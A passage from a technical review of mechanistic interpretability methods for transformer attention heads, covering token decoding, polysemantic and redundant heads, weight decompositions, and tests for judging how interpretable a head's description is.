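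Removing the highest-scoring direction from an inhibition head generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, although removing it from L7H3 had little effect. The researchers also replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of one singular vector, so the output contained no information from the prompt. For one direction of L8H10, a negative multiple made the mover head avoid the first name in the prompt, and a positive multiple made it avoid the second. This happened whichever name was the correct answer, so the direction represents a position in the order of names rather than a particular name. Other directions and random heads did not have this effect.

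If a head writes a signal like this, the head's direct effect on the logits should be small compared with its total effect. The researcher can remove the suspected signal, see which later heads change, and repeat the removal while holding those heads' outputs at their original values. If the model's answers then recover, the signal acts through those heads.

A signal of this kind can't explain the effect that Campregher and colleagues measured for L21H7, because that effect was a direct contribution to the logits. The head might also write such a signal, but that would be a separate effect.

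### Rebuilding a vector from its decoded tokens

A more general test is to check whether the decoded tokens contain enough information to reproduce a vector's effect. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) ran this test on vectors that make a model perform a task. They gave GPT-J prompts with several examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, and found the ten heads whose outputs did most to restore the right answer when the examples were scrambled. They summed those heads' average outputs for each task to get its function vector. Adding this vector while the model processed prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

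Many function vectors decoded to sensible words. The one for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for antonyms gave "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate". The one for translating English into French gave nonsense. Todd and colleagues then built new vectors that decoded to the same scores for the top 100 tokens, or for the whole vocabulary, and used them in place of the originals:

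| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top tokens preserve much of the effect for capitals but almost none for antonyms, even though the antonym tokens seem to describe the task well. The French vector works nearly as well when rebuilt from all its scores, so decoding preserves the information, but it is spread over thousands of tokens, too many for a person to read. The results for capitals varied widely between runs, which may be why using all the tokens appears to do worse than using 100.

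In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested newer models with a related kind of vector, the difference between average residual vectors with and without examples. Some of these vectors produced the right answer more than 90% of the time but decoded to incoherent tokens. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding a vector worked even though the logit lens could not find the right answer at any layer of the unmodified model. Accuracy above 10% counted as success, which is a low bar. A small neural network trained to find the answer succeeded in 5 of those 10 cases, so about half of the failures were due to the logit lens rather than missing information.

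An unreadable list is therefore poor evidence that a head writes a signal that can't be translated into tokens. A readable list can also describe only part of an effect. Adler and colleagues built function vectors for GPT-2 by subtracting each head's expected output from its average output on a task, and decoded them with the J-lens. In the head that decoded best for capitals, cities that had never appeared in the task had a median rank of 34 in the vocabulary, compared with about 21,000 for unrelated words. When they added the full vector to a prompt, GPT-2 named a capital on all 120 test questions, so the tokens had correctly identified the category of answer that the vector promotes. However, GPT-2 named the right capital only once.

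The same rebuilding test would work for a single head. A researcher could replace L21H7's output with a vector rebuilt from its food, clothing and hobby words, and measure how much of the effect on organizations remains.

### The order of the tests

It makes sense to check whether the decoded directions matter before trying to explain their words, and to leave the search for a later reader until last because it requires the most interventions:

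1. **Delete the decoded directions.** Compare the change in predictions on the domain's prompts and on general text with the change from deleting other directions that contribute equally large vectors. If nothing much changes in either case, discard the word list and decode the directions that do matter. If only general text changes, look for a second function.
2. **Swap the content.** If the directions matter for the domain, put other kinds of words in the same role. If the effect follows them, describe the head by its operation and explain the domain effect by how often those questions call for it.
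3. **Look for a later reader.** If the head's total effect is much larger than its direct effect, remove the suspected signal and find the later heads that respond. Conclude that the signal has no good token translation only if scaling it changes those heads in a predictable way and other lenses also fail to decode it.

The decoded words are probably a fair description of what the head does if the decoded directions matter, their effect depends on the kind of word, and most of that effect is direct. In that case, the researcher should question the domain label instead, for example by checking whether the questions about organizations associated with L21H7 are mostly about companies that sell food or clothing.

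## Testing for several jobs in one head and one job shared by many heads

L21H7 may also do two unrelated jobs, one involving food, clothing and hobbies and another that affects answers about organizations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it handles recipes through 20 singular directions with singular values near 5, and company names through two directions with values near 1. Someone who decodes the top ten directions sees only food. On questions about organizations, the head attends to company names, whose vectors have almost no component along the food directions, so the two small directions produce the head's whole effect. The description based on decoded tokens and the one based on the head's effect are both correct, because they describe different jobs.

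Looking only at a head's strongest examples can hide one of its jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes every head in GPT-2 small by its ten most closely associated features, and warns that a head with several roles can appear to have only one if that role is more salient than the others. A researcher who suspects a second job therefore has to run the head on a broad range of text, then check whether behaviours that look different to a person also differ inside the head.

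### Three behaviours in a line-width head

Luger and colleagues did this for a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified it as a line-width head, which helps to compute how many characters have passed since the last line break. On general text it did two other things as well:

| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | A line break | The previous line break |
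| Years | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

The last two behaviours occur because the tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens and long words into several. Together, the three behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers looked at.

Different tokens can produce similar vectors inside a head, so the three behaviours might be one. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it moved the largest vectors, then plotted each set along the directions in which it varied most. All three plots showed separate clusters, which matched the three behaviours when the researchers sorted the pairs by simple rules about tokens. The same method had shown a single cloud for the answer-selection head.

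Luger and colleagues use these plots to generate hypotheses, not to test them, because clusters can differ along directions that vary a lot but don't affect the attention score. They propose a more direct test but haven't run it. It would involve finding weights for three heads that each perform one behaviour, then checking whether the three together reproduce the original head's output.

The attention patterns and the feature pairs both suggested that the head joins the two halves of any year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues put every year in turn into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cutoff. Because that range covers 987 of the 1,000 years, a random sample of 20 years would miss the cutoff 77% of the time. Wrongly assuming that the head handles every year could matter more on real text, where recent years probably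 come up more often than medieval ones.

### Earlier polysemantic heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found a head that does several jobs when processing text, although its weights suggest only one. A successor head advances an ordered sequence, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "1" to "2". To find such heads, they passed tokens through the first MLP block, a head's OV matrix and the unembedding. A head qualified if it ranked the next item above every other item in the sequence for more than half of the tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, L12H0 scored highest.

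They then ran the model on 128 random passages of ordinary text and replaced L12H0's direct contribution to the output with its average. Where this raised the loss, they sorted the cases by what the head had attended to and which token came next. Succession accounted for 38% of the head's reduction in loss. The head also helped complete acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", copy earlier tokens, and predict items further along a sequence, such as "third" after "first". About 29% fitted none of these categories.

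The categories are fairly loose. For instance, a case counted as copying if the correct token had already appeared and was at one of the five most attended positions, which doesn't prove that the head copied it. The acronyms are still good evidence of a second job, since nothing about weekdays or numbers would lead a researcher to expect them. Gould and colleagues point out that the two jobs can compete. A text that mentions "the First Limited Corporation" could continue with either "Second" or "FLC".

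Another early case is L1H4 in a four-layer model that has attention layers but no MLP blocks. Researchers had seen it act as an induction head in one part of a prompt and attend to recent tokens in another. They classified about 5 million rows of its attention pattern and then wrote prompts for three of its behaviours. On each prompt, they made the head attend only to the start token at the one position where they expected the behaviour to matter:

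| Behaviour | Correct top prediction, before → after | Probability of correct token, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending from one indented line to a more deeply indented one | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to the previous token | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The same change at other positions had little effect. Unlike the clusters for the line-width head, these results show that the model's predictions depended on each behaviour. But the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out these behaviours, so the results don't show how much each one matters in ordinary text.

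The diffuse heads in Oskin's census of Mistral-7B may also have several jobs, or one job that spans several of the census's categories.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

A model uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Researchers often explain polysemantic neurons this way, but Luger and colleagues point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition.

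A neuron in an MLP block can write along only one direction. Suppose a neuron responds to both academic citations and Korean text, and its write direction is (1, 1). A strong response to either one might add (3, 3) to the residual stream, so later components need other neurons to tell which it was. A head, however, can write in as many independent directions as its value vectors have dimensions. The line-width head could write (3, 0) for a year and (0, 3) for a line break. Without using other heads, a later component that reads only the first coordinate would receive the year but not the line break.

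Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head works like this. Its outputs form clusters, which suggests that later components could distinguish its behaviours, but other heads might still do part of the same job.

If L21H7 has two jobs of this kind, a researcher can separate them by comparing its outputs on the organization prompts with its outputs on the general texts where it writes most strongly. If the two sets of outputs lie along different directions, deleting either set of directions should damage only one job. Finding these directions from the outputs is better than using the SVD of the weights, because the SVD's directions must be orthogonal. If the two jobs write along overlapping directions, a single singular direction can mix them.

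### When removing the main heads is not enough

The opposite problem is a job that depends on many heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for groups of connected heads using only the weights. For a head that writes with matrix $W$ and a later component that reads with matrix $R$, the strength of their connection is

$$C = \frac{\lVert W R \rVert_F}{\lVert W \rVert_F\, \lVert R \rVert_F}$$

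This is the composition score for whole heads, which Merullo and colleagues had found too noisy to use. Wang makes it more useful by comparing each score with those of other pairs of heads that have the same type of connection and are the same number of layers apart. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections stood out. A standard clustering algorithm divided the connected heads into five groups, one of which contained all five heads with the highest induction scores.

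To measure induction, Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the copy. Wang then replaced heads' outputs with their averages and measured how much of the gain disappeared:

| Model | Top five induction heads | Group size | Group without those heads | Whole group | Random heads outside the group |
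|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 30 | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 47 | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 184 | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 32 | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 25 | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 443 | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

(Each random set has as many heads as the whole group. Above 100%, the model predicted the copy worse than the original block.)

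Removing the five clearest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain. Removing the full groups did far more damage, but they contain five to almost 90 times as many heads, so a comparison with random heads is essential. That comparison is most convincing in GPT-2 small and medium. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads did as much damage as removing the induction heads, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence. The group in Pythia-2.8B has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer had to include 222 of the group's heads, and removing these sets eliminated 90.5% of the gain, so it is hard to attribute the group's effect to this particular choice of heads.

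Wang attributes the pattern to redundancy, and results from removing heads in GPT-2 small support this. Induction heads need an earlier head to record which token came before each position. L4H11 does this, and its weights connect to every induction head's keys more strongly than any other head's do. Yet removing it reduced the gain by only 1.9%. Removing the group's other 24 non-induction heads reduced it by 13.5%, which is within the range for random heads. Removing all 25 together reduced it by 72.9%, far more than the two separate reductions combined, so L4H11 and the other 24 heads can evidently compensate for each other's removal.

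Redundancy differs from attention superposition, however, because heads that back each other up can each be easy to interpret. Some of the group's heads probably also carry out an earlier step, as L4H11 does, so induction may need several jobs done in sequence as well as several heads for the same job.

The result matters for anyone who ablates a single head. If removing L21H7 barely changed answers about organizations, other heads might be compensating for the loss. To check, a researcher could remove L21H7 together with other heads that have similar effects on those answers, and compare the damage with the summed damage from removing each alone.

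### Weight components that span heads

Wang's method still treats heads as the basic units. Bushnaq and colleagues instead split the weights, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They apply it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components that each read one direction and write one direction. Training favours decompositions in which only a few components matter on any given input. The model must also keep working when the researchers switch off any combination of the other components, including combinations that an adversary picks to do the most damage.

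They decompose the query weights of all six heads as one matrix, so a single component can affect several heads. In the notation of the earlier sections, the query weights of head $h$ become

$$W_Q^h \approx \sum_c v_c\,(u_c^h)^{\top}$$

All heads share the read direction $v_c$, but each head has its own $u_c^h$, which determines how it uses what the component reads. The key weights split in the same way, so an attention score is a sum over pairs of one query component and one key component.

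Layer 1 has only 15 active query components and 48 active key components. None of them lies entirely within one head, which suggests shared computation but doesn't prove it. The researchers therefore worked through three behaviours:

- **Attending to recent tokens.** One query component and one key component are active on almost every token, and their interaction is strongest at short distances. L1H1 is the layer's clearest previous-token head, but the same pair acts in other heads too.
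- **Attending to the last syntax boundary.** The same query component interacts with a key component for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. L1H4 looks far back for them, while L1H0 and L1H5 look a few tokens back.
- **Recognising "it is" and "there is".** A query component for verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with one key component for "it" and another mainly for "there". This happens mostly in L1H3 and to a lesser extent in L1H5. The detector is overactive, and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

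The evidence is strongest for attention to recent tokens. Removing one query component sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it, while removing any other query component made no visible difference. The evidence for the other two behaviours is how strongly the components interact and how much those interactions contribute to attention on example texts.

These behaviours also show how one head can share several jobs with other heads. About 60% of L1H1's attention goes to the previous token, and part of the rest comes from the syntax-boundary pair. Someone who studied L1H1 alone would find that it is polysemantic but miss that its neighbours perform versions of both jobs.

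The decomposition is only approximate. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and randomly weakening the components that shouldn't matter raises it to 2.84. The decomposition withstands about 20 steps of adversarial search fairly well, but by 160 steps the adversary finds ways of weakening those components that ruin the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can exploit random interference between unused weights, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

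### What each decomposition leaves hard to read

VPD is one of several ways to replace heads with smaller units. A sparse autoencoder trained on an attention layer's output splits the heads' combined output into features, so it can recover a feature that several heads write together. Because it uses only that output, it can't explain why the heads attended where they did. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues add that the heads contributing to such a feature can vary from prompt to prompt. They prefer a multi-token transcoder, which learns features at the source position and moves each one with a fixed mixture of the layer's existing attention patterns. This shows where a feature comes from and where it goes, but it doesn't explain the attention patterns themselves.

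*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, a trained replacement for the whole attention layer. In Pythia-160M, it replaces the 12 heads of each layer with about 6,000 units. Each unit writes along a single direction, and only 64 are active at any token. One unit concerns Apple and its products, including the iPhone. If L21H7 contained units this narrow, its clothing words and its effect on companies might belong to the same unit or to separate ones.

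Lorsa learns new attention patterns, but they are no simpler than the original ones. The model got noticeably worse when He et al. gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions than the original heads use, so they kept the full size and made each group of 64 units share queries and keys. They acknowledge that it isn't clear whether units in a group can be understood independently. Most units also never activate.

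| Method | What it splits | What stays hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | The layer's combined output | Why the heads attended where they did |
| Multi-token transcoder | The movement of features between positions | How the original attention patterns arise |
| Lorsa | The layer, into many small units | Large query and key weights that many units share |
| VPD | The weight matrices, across all heads | How dozens of components combine into one behaviour |

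All four methods use units that write along one direction, which suits a narrow fact better than a general operation. Luger and colleagues expect attention-output autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa to split behaviours that need many directions, such as copying or succession, into many fragments. Lorsa does have separate induction units for "you", for surnames and for abbreviations. VPD has a similar problem, since its syntax-boundary key component is associated with at least 17 value components. Smaller units can also still be polysemantic, since some VPD components seem to serve two unrelated computations depending on the sign of their input.

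None of these methods has yet separated the three behaviours of the line-width head. Luger and colleagues suggest trying autoencoders, transcoders and Lorsa on early heads of this kind, where a researcher already knows what the right answer should look like.

### Is there a confirmed case of attention superposition?

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected attention superposition but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". A paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, dated April but posted in October, gives good evidence that one small but real language model spreads behaviours across heads.

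The two statements don't conflict, because they rest on different standards. Luger and colleagues require a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. Attention to recent tokens in the small model doesn't meet this standard, because L1H1 is recognisable on its own as a previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "superposition" for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them across. They worked out three behaviours in a layer of six heads, so they don't claim to have found superposition either.

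Other evidence makes attention superposition more likely but doesn't supply the missing example. Jermyn et al. compared ordinary multi-token transcoders with a version in which each feature could use only one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. This moderately raised the researchers' confidence in attention superposition, though they presented the work as preliminary. He et al. estimate that about 25% of Lorsa's units draw on several original heads. Their example is the induction unit for "you" in Pythia-160M, which is split almost equally between L5H0 and L5H7. But both are induction heads, so each can already be interpreted on its own.

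Confirming that several heads share one job would require heads that make no sense individually, a clear rule that describes their combined attention, and an ablation showing that the model relies on the combination. If nobody can find a consistent description of L21H7, the other heads in layer 21 would be a reasonable place to look for the rest of the behaviour.

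## Judging how interpretable a head is

To decide whether a description of a head is good enough, researchers need a standard, but published "interpretability" scores measure at least four different things:

- **Coherence.** Do the head's decoded tokens share a theme that people can recognise?
- **Prediction.** Does a description of the head predict how it behaves on new text?
- **Coverage.** How much of what the head does fits the description?
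- **Replacement.** If something built from the description takes over the head's work, does the model's output stay the same?

A head can do well on one of these and badly on another, and a single score that averaged the four would hide the difference. Suppose a head's top tokens are all first names, and the description "copies names" is right for 95% of the names the head attends to. If names account for only 20% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, the description still misses most of what the head does.

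Kadem and Zheng distinguish a plausible account of a head, which matches human intuitions, from a faithful one, which correctly predicts what happens when researchers intervene. Coherence is evidence that an account is plausible, but not that it is faithful.

### Testing coherence

The simplest test of coherence is blind rating, as suggested earlier for the six Pythia heads. People name each list's theme, or say it has none, without knowing whether the list came from the head, another head or a random direction. A language model can rate the lists if people check a sample, as people did for Elhelo and Geva's GPT-4o labels.

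An odd-token-out test is stricter because each question has a right answer. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced the original version for topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. As Mayhew (2013) describes it in a presentation of the paper, the tester takes the five most probable words in a topic, adds a word that is improbable there but probable in another topic, shuffles the six, and asks a person to find the intruder.

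*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the test to sparse-autoencoder features. Raters saw four short passages that activated a feature and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Across 56 features, human accuracy averaged 65%. It exceeded 80% for a third of the features and fell below 30% for one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy was generally lower, but its rank correlation with human accuracy across features was 0.85. The human raters were the researchers themselves, so other people might do worse.

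To test a head, the researcher can show a rater four of the top tokens from one singular direction and a fifth from a different direction's list, and ask which one doesn't belong. The fifth should match the others in frequency, capitalisation and whether it is a whole word. Otherwise the rater could find it without noticing any theme.

A correct answer does not identify the theme. A rater could pick out "justice" from "aluminum", "algae", "almond" and "Alabama" by spelling alone.

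### Twenty-six out of forty

Suppose a researcher writes four questions for each of ten directions in a head, and another 40 for random directions. Each question has five choices, so someone guessing would get about 8 right in each set of 40.

| Source of the tokens | Correct | Accuracy | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 26 of 40 | 65% | Less than one in a billion |
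| Random directions | 9 of 40 | 22.5% | 41% |

If we assume that the rater either recognises the intruder or guesses blindly, we can estimate the share of questions on which the rater recognised it. With accuracy $a$, the share is

$$s = \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

This gives 56% for the head and 3% for the random directions.

The random directions are necessary because the rater's accuracy on them could exceed 20%. Similar words tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so even a random direction can have related words at the top of its list. If the rater had found 20 of 40 intruders for random directions, finding 26 for the head would be weak evidence that the head is interpretable. The random directions must also go through the model's real unembedding, or the comparison will miss this effect.

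The table treats the 40 questions as independent, but they come from only ten directions. A total of 26 could also come from perfect scores on six directions and only 2 correct answers to the 16 questions on the other four. The researcher should report the score for each direction as well as the total.

A score can also beat chance without being high. A rater who found 13 of 40 intruders would beat chance at the 5% significance level but still get about two thirds of the questions wrong. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, counts a feature as interpretable only if accuracy reaches 50%. A 5% significance test, which the paper treats as a weaker criterion, would have passed 61 of its 141 features.

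Even a high score is not evidence of what the head does, because the researcher calculated it from the token lists alone. Reversing the sign of $W_O$, dividing it by 1,000, or changing $W_Q$ and $W_K$ so that the head attends only to the start token would greatly change what the head does without changing the words on the lists, so the rater would still score 26 out of 40. A low score is no more informative about function. The function vector for translating English into French worked even though it decoded to nonsense.

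### Predicting behaviour on new text

A prediction test checks a description of a head on text that wasn't used to write the description. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* gives a good example. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, L5H1 and L5H5. Their features suggested that L5H1 continues a repeat mainly when at least two tokens match, while L5H5 needs only one.

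The researchers first tested this on repeated random tokens. L5H1's induction score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 when more than one token matched, while L5H5's was already 0.7 with a single match. They then changed a token in real passages with longer matches so that only one token still matched. L5H1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but L5H5's stayed at 0.43. The description correctly predicted how the heads would differ on new inputs and how they would respond to an intervention.

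A description can fail in several ways, which Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, measure separately for neurons and features:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether text written to fit the description activates the feature |
| Responsiveness | Whether natural text that fits the description activates it more than other text |
| Purity | Whether strong activations occur only on text that fits |
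| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's activation can make the model write more about the concept |

For example, one feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described as "belt". Text written to fit that description did not reliably activate the feature, so clarity was low even though responsiveness and purity were high. Puri and colleagues also examined a popular single score, which measures how well a language model can simulate a feature's activations from its description. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 10% of features by this score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the average feature, and worse purity.

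A feature's strongest examples also don't show what prevents it from activating. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each head in GPT-2 small and tried to write rules that predict when its features are active. Many rules have the form "this token, then later that one". For example, one feature is active when "then" follows "If". About 100 such rules were enough to describe most features well, but they worked less well in later layers.

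Other rules describe suppression. In an illustration from the paper, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", but Montreal followed by "speaks" suppresses it. Someone who read only the strongest examples would see other Canadian cities and miss the exception. Friedman and colleagues found signs of such rules in more than a quarter of features, even in the first layer. They measured accuracy on each feature's 100 strongest examples and 100 texts on which it was inactive, so their results don't show how well the rules predict weak activations.

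A researcher testing a description of a head should therefore include inputs on which the description predicts no effect and, where possible, try every member of a category, as in the sweep over years for the line-width head.

### Good predictions in a random model

Even accurate predictions should be compared with a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes, including Pythia-6.9B, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to identify the tokens that activated each feature.

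In many settings, descriptions of features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token received a fresh random embedding. The gap between trained and random models was larger in the smallest models. *SAEBench* (2025) likewise found only slightly higher automated interpretability scores for a trained model than for a random one, but much larger differences on most of its other measures.

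Heap and colleagues suggest a reason. Features in the random models tended to activate on one token or a few. A feature that activates only on "Monday" is easy to describe and predict, even though the model has learned nothing about Mondays. In the trained models, features in later layers depended less on individual tokens, but this does not raise their scores.

The corresponding check for a head is to replace its weights with random ones of the same scale, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and repeat the procedure. Token lists from heads have done well on versions of this check. Millidge and Black found no themes with random matrices, and Elhelo and Geva found few relations.

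### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* is the most complete attempt to describe all the heads in one model. Its researchers trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of the layer's 12 heads, joined end to end. They took these outputs before $W_O$, which would have mixed the heads together, so each feature direction $d_i$ splits into 12 slices, one per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

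$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

In an invented layer with three heads, a feature whose slices have lengths 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 belongs 60% to the first head.

For each of the 144 heads, the researchers inspected the ten features with the highest shares. They looked at the texts that activated each feature, the earlier tokens that contributed to it and the words it promoted, then noted what the ten had in common. Heads in the first four layers mostly had features for single tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens. The middle layers had more abstract features, such as features for phrases about reasoning and justification, and the features in the last layer were mainly about grammar.

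In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The researchers concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. They checked one of these, L10H2, without the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. On both tasks, ablating it raised the loss more than ablating any other head in layer 10.

The 90% figure depends on how strictly the researchers judged relatedness. In another eight heads, only one or two of the ten features didn't fit, and counting these heads as having a single task would lower the estimate to about 85%. The estimate also depends on how broadly they defined a task. They acknowledge that they may have missed some single-task heads because they overlooked what the features had in common. They may also have counted some heads as single-task that actually have several tasks,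 because ten features are a small sample.

The survey includes every head but does not measure how much of each head's output the top features explain, because the attribution score measures only the head's share of each feature. A head could contribute 90% of each of ten features that together make up 5% of its output. Features shared evenly among several heads may not reach any head's top ten. The autoencoders were also imperfect. Depending on the layer, using their reconstructions preserved 76–99% of the layer's contribution to lowering the loss, and the researchers could interpret about 80% of a random sample of features.

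The ablation that McDougall and colleagues used for L10H7 is a better way to measure coverage than explained variance, because it measures coverage as a share of the head's own effect. Explained variance is easier to compute, but it also counts parts of the output that later layers don't use.

### Replacing attention with programs

A replacement test asks whether the model still works when something readable does part of the head's job. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* applies this test to attention patterns in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. (It also studies BERT, whose heads were harder to describe.) The researchers proceeded as follows:

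1. They recorded each head's attention on short children's stories and kept the largest 2.5% of the weights as examples.
2. They gave the examples to a language model, which wrote a Python program to predict the head's attention from the text alone. The program could use standard tools for parsing grammar.
3. They scored the program, showed the language model its best and worst predictions, and asked for one revision.
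4. They tried every program in the resulting library on every head and kept the best match for each.

The score is the overlap between the real attention weights $A$ and the predicted weights $\hat A$, called intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0. The smaller of the two values for each token add up to 0.7 and the larger add up to 1.3, so the score is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Because the actual and predicted weights each sum to one, the score is $m/(2-m)$ when the prediction overlaps with a share $m$ of the head's attention.

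The best programs averaged 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, according to the paper's main text, but its appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%). A program that scores 69% places about 82% of the attention correctly, and one that scores 61% places about 76% correctly.

These figures are less impressive if much of the attention goes to a sink. A program that always attends to the first token would score 74% on a head that gives that token 85% of its attention, while missing what the head does with the other 15%. The best-matching programs for many GPT-2 heads attend mainly to the first token. The paper compares its programs with uniform attention and with attention to random tokens, but a program that always picks the first token would be a more demanding baseline.

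The library also shows that a program can match a head well without describing that head specifically. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, a program written for another head scored higher than the one written for that head. Picking the best of hundreds of programs can also inflate the score, unless the researcher scores the chosen program again on new text.

### What the replacement cost

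The researchers then inserted the programs' attention patterns into the models, starting with the best matches. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by as little as 16% on average across the three models, an increase of about 0.15 in loss.

Replacing only 5–10% of the heads with programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. Setting the same heads' outputs to zero was much less harmful. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the matched programs did better than zeroing at every replacement level. In TinyLlama, there was no visible difference between the two until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed, probably because the best-matched heads were mostly attention sinks that had little effect on the model's performance.

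Accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks stayed about the same when programs replaced 30–40% of the heads. The researchers take this as evidence that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. That claim is too strong, because deleting the heads gave nearly the same results until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The clearest evidence for the programs is that perplexity in GPT-2 and Llama-3B was lower when they replaced heads than when the heads were deleted.

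Even a perfect program of this kind would explain only where the head attends, because the head keeps its original OV matrix. To explain a head like L21H7, a researcher would need to replace both the attention pattern and the OV matrix, for example with one rule that picks the tokens to attend to and another that specifies which logits to raise or lower.

### Automated descriptions of single weights

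Researchers can also train models whose parts are easier to describe. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. This makes the model less capable for its size, and they struggled to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

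Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate conditions as short Python functions. One condition was that the current token is "import" or "from".

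To score a condition $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ holds. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ holds, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

They also computed the inverse, which is the same quantity with the weight restored only where $f$ does not hold. A good condition has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The final score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. A weight passes if its best condition scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. The limit on positions excludes conditions that are almost always true.

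| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

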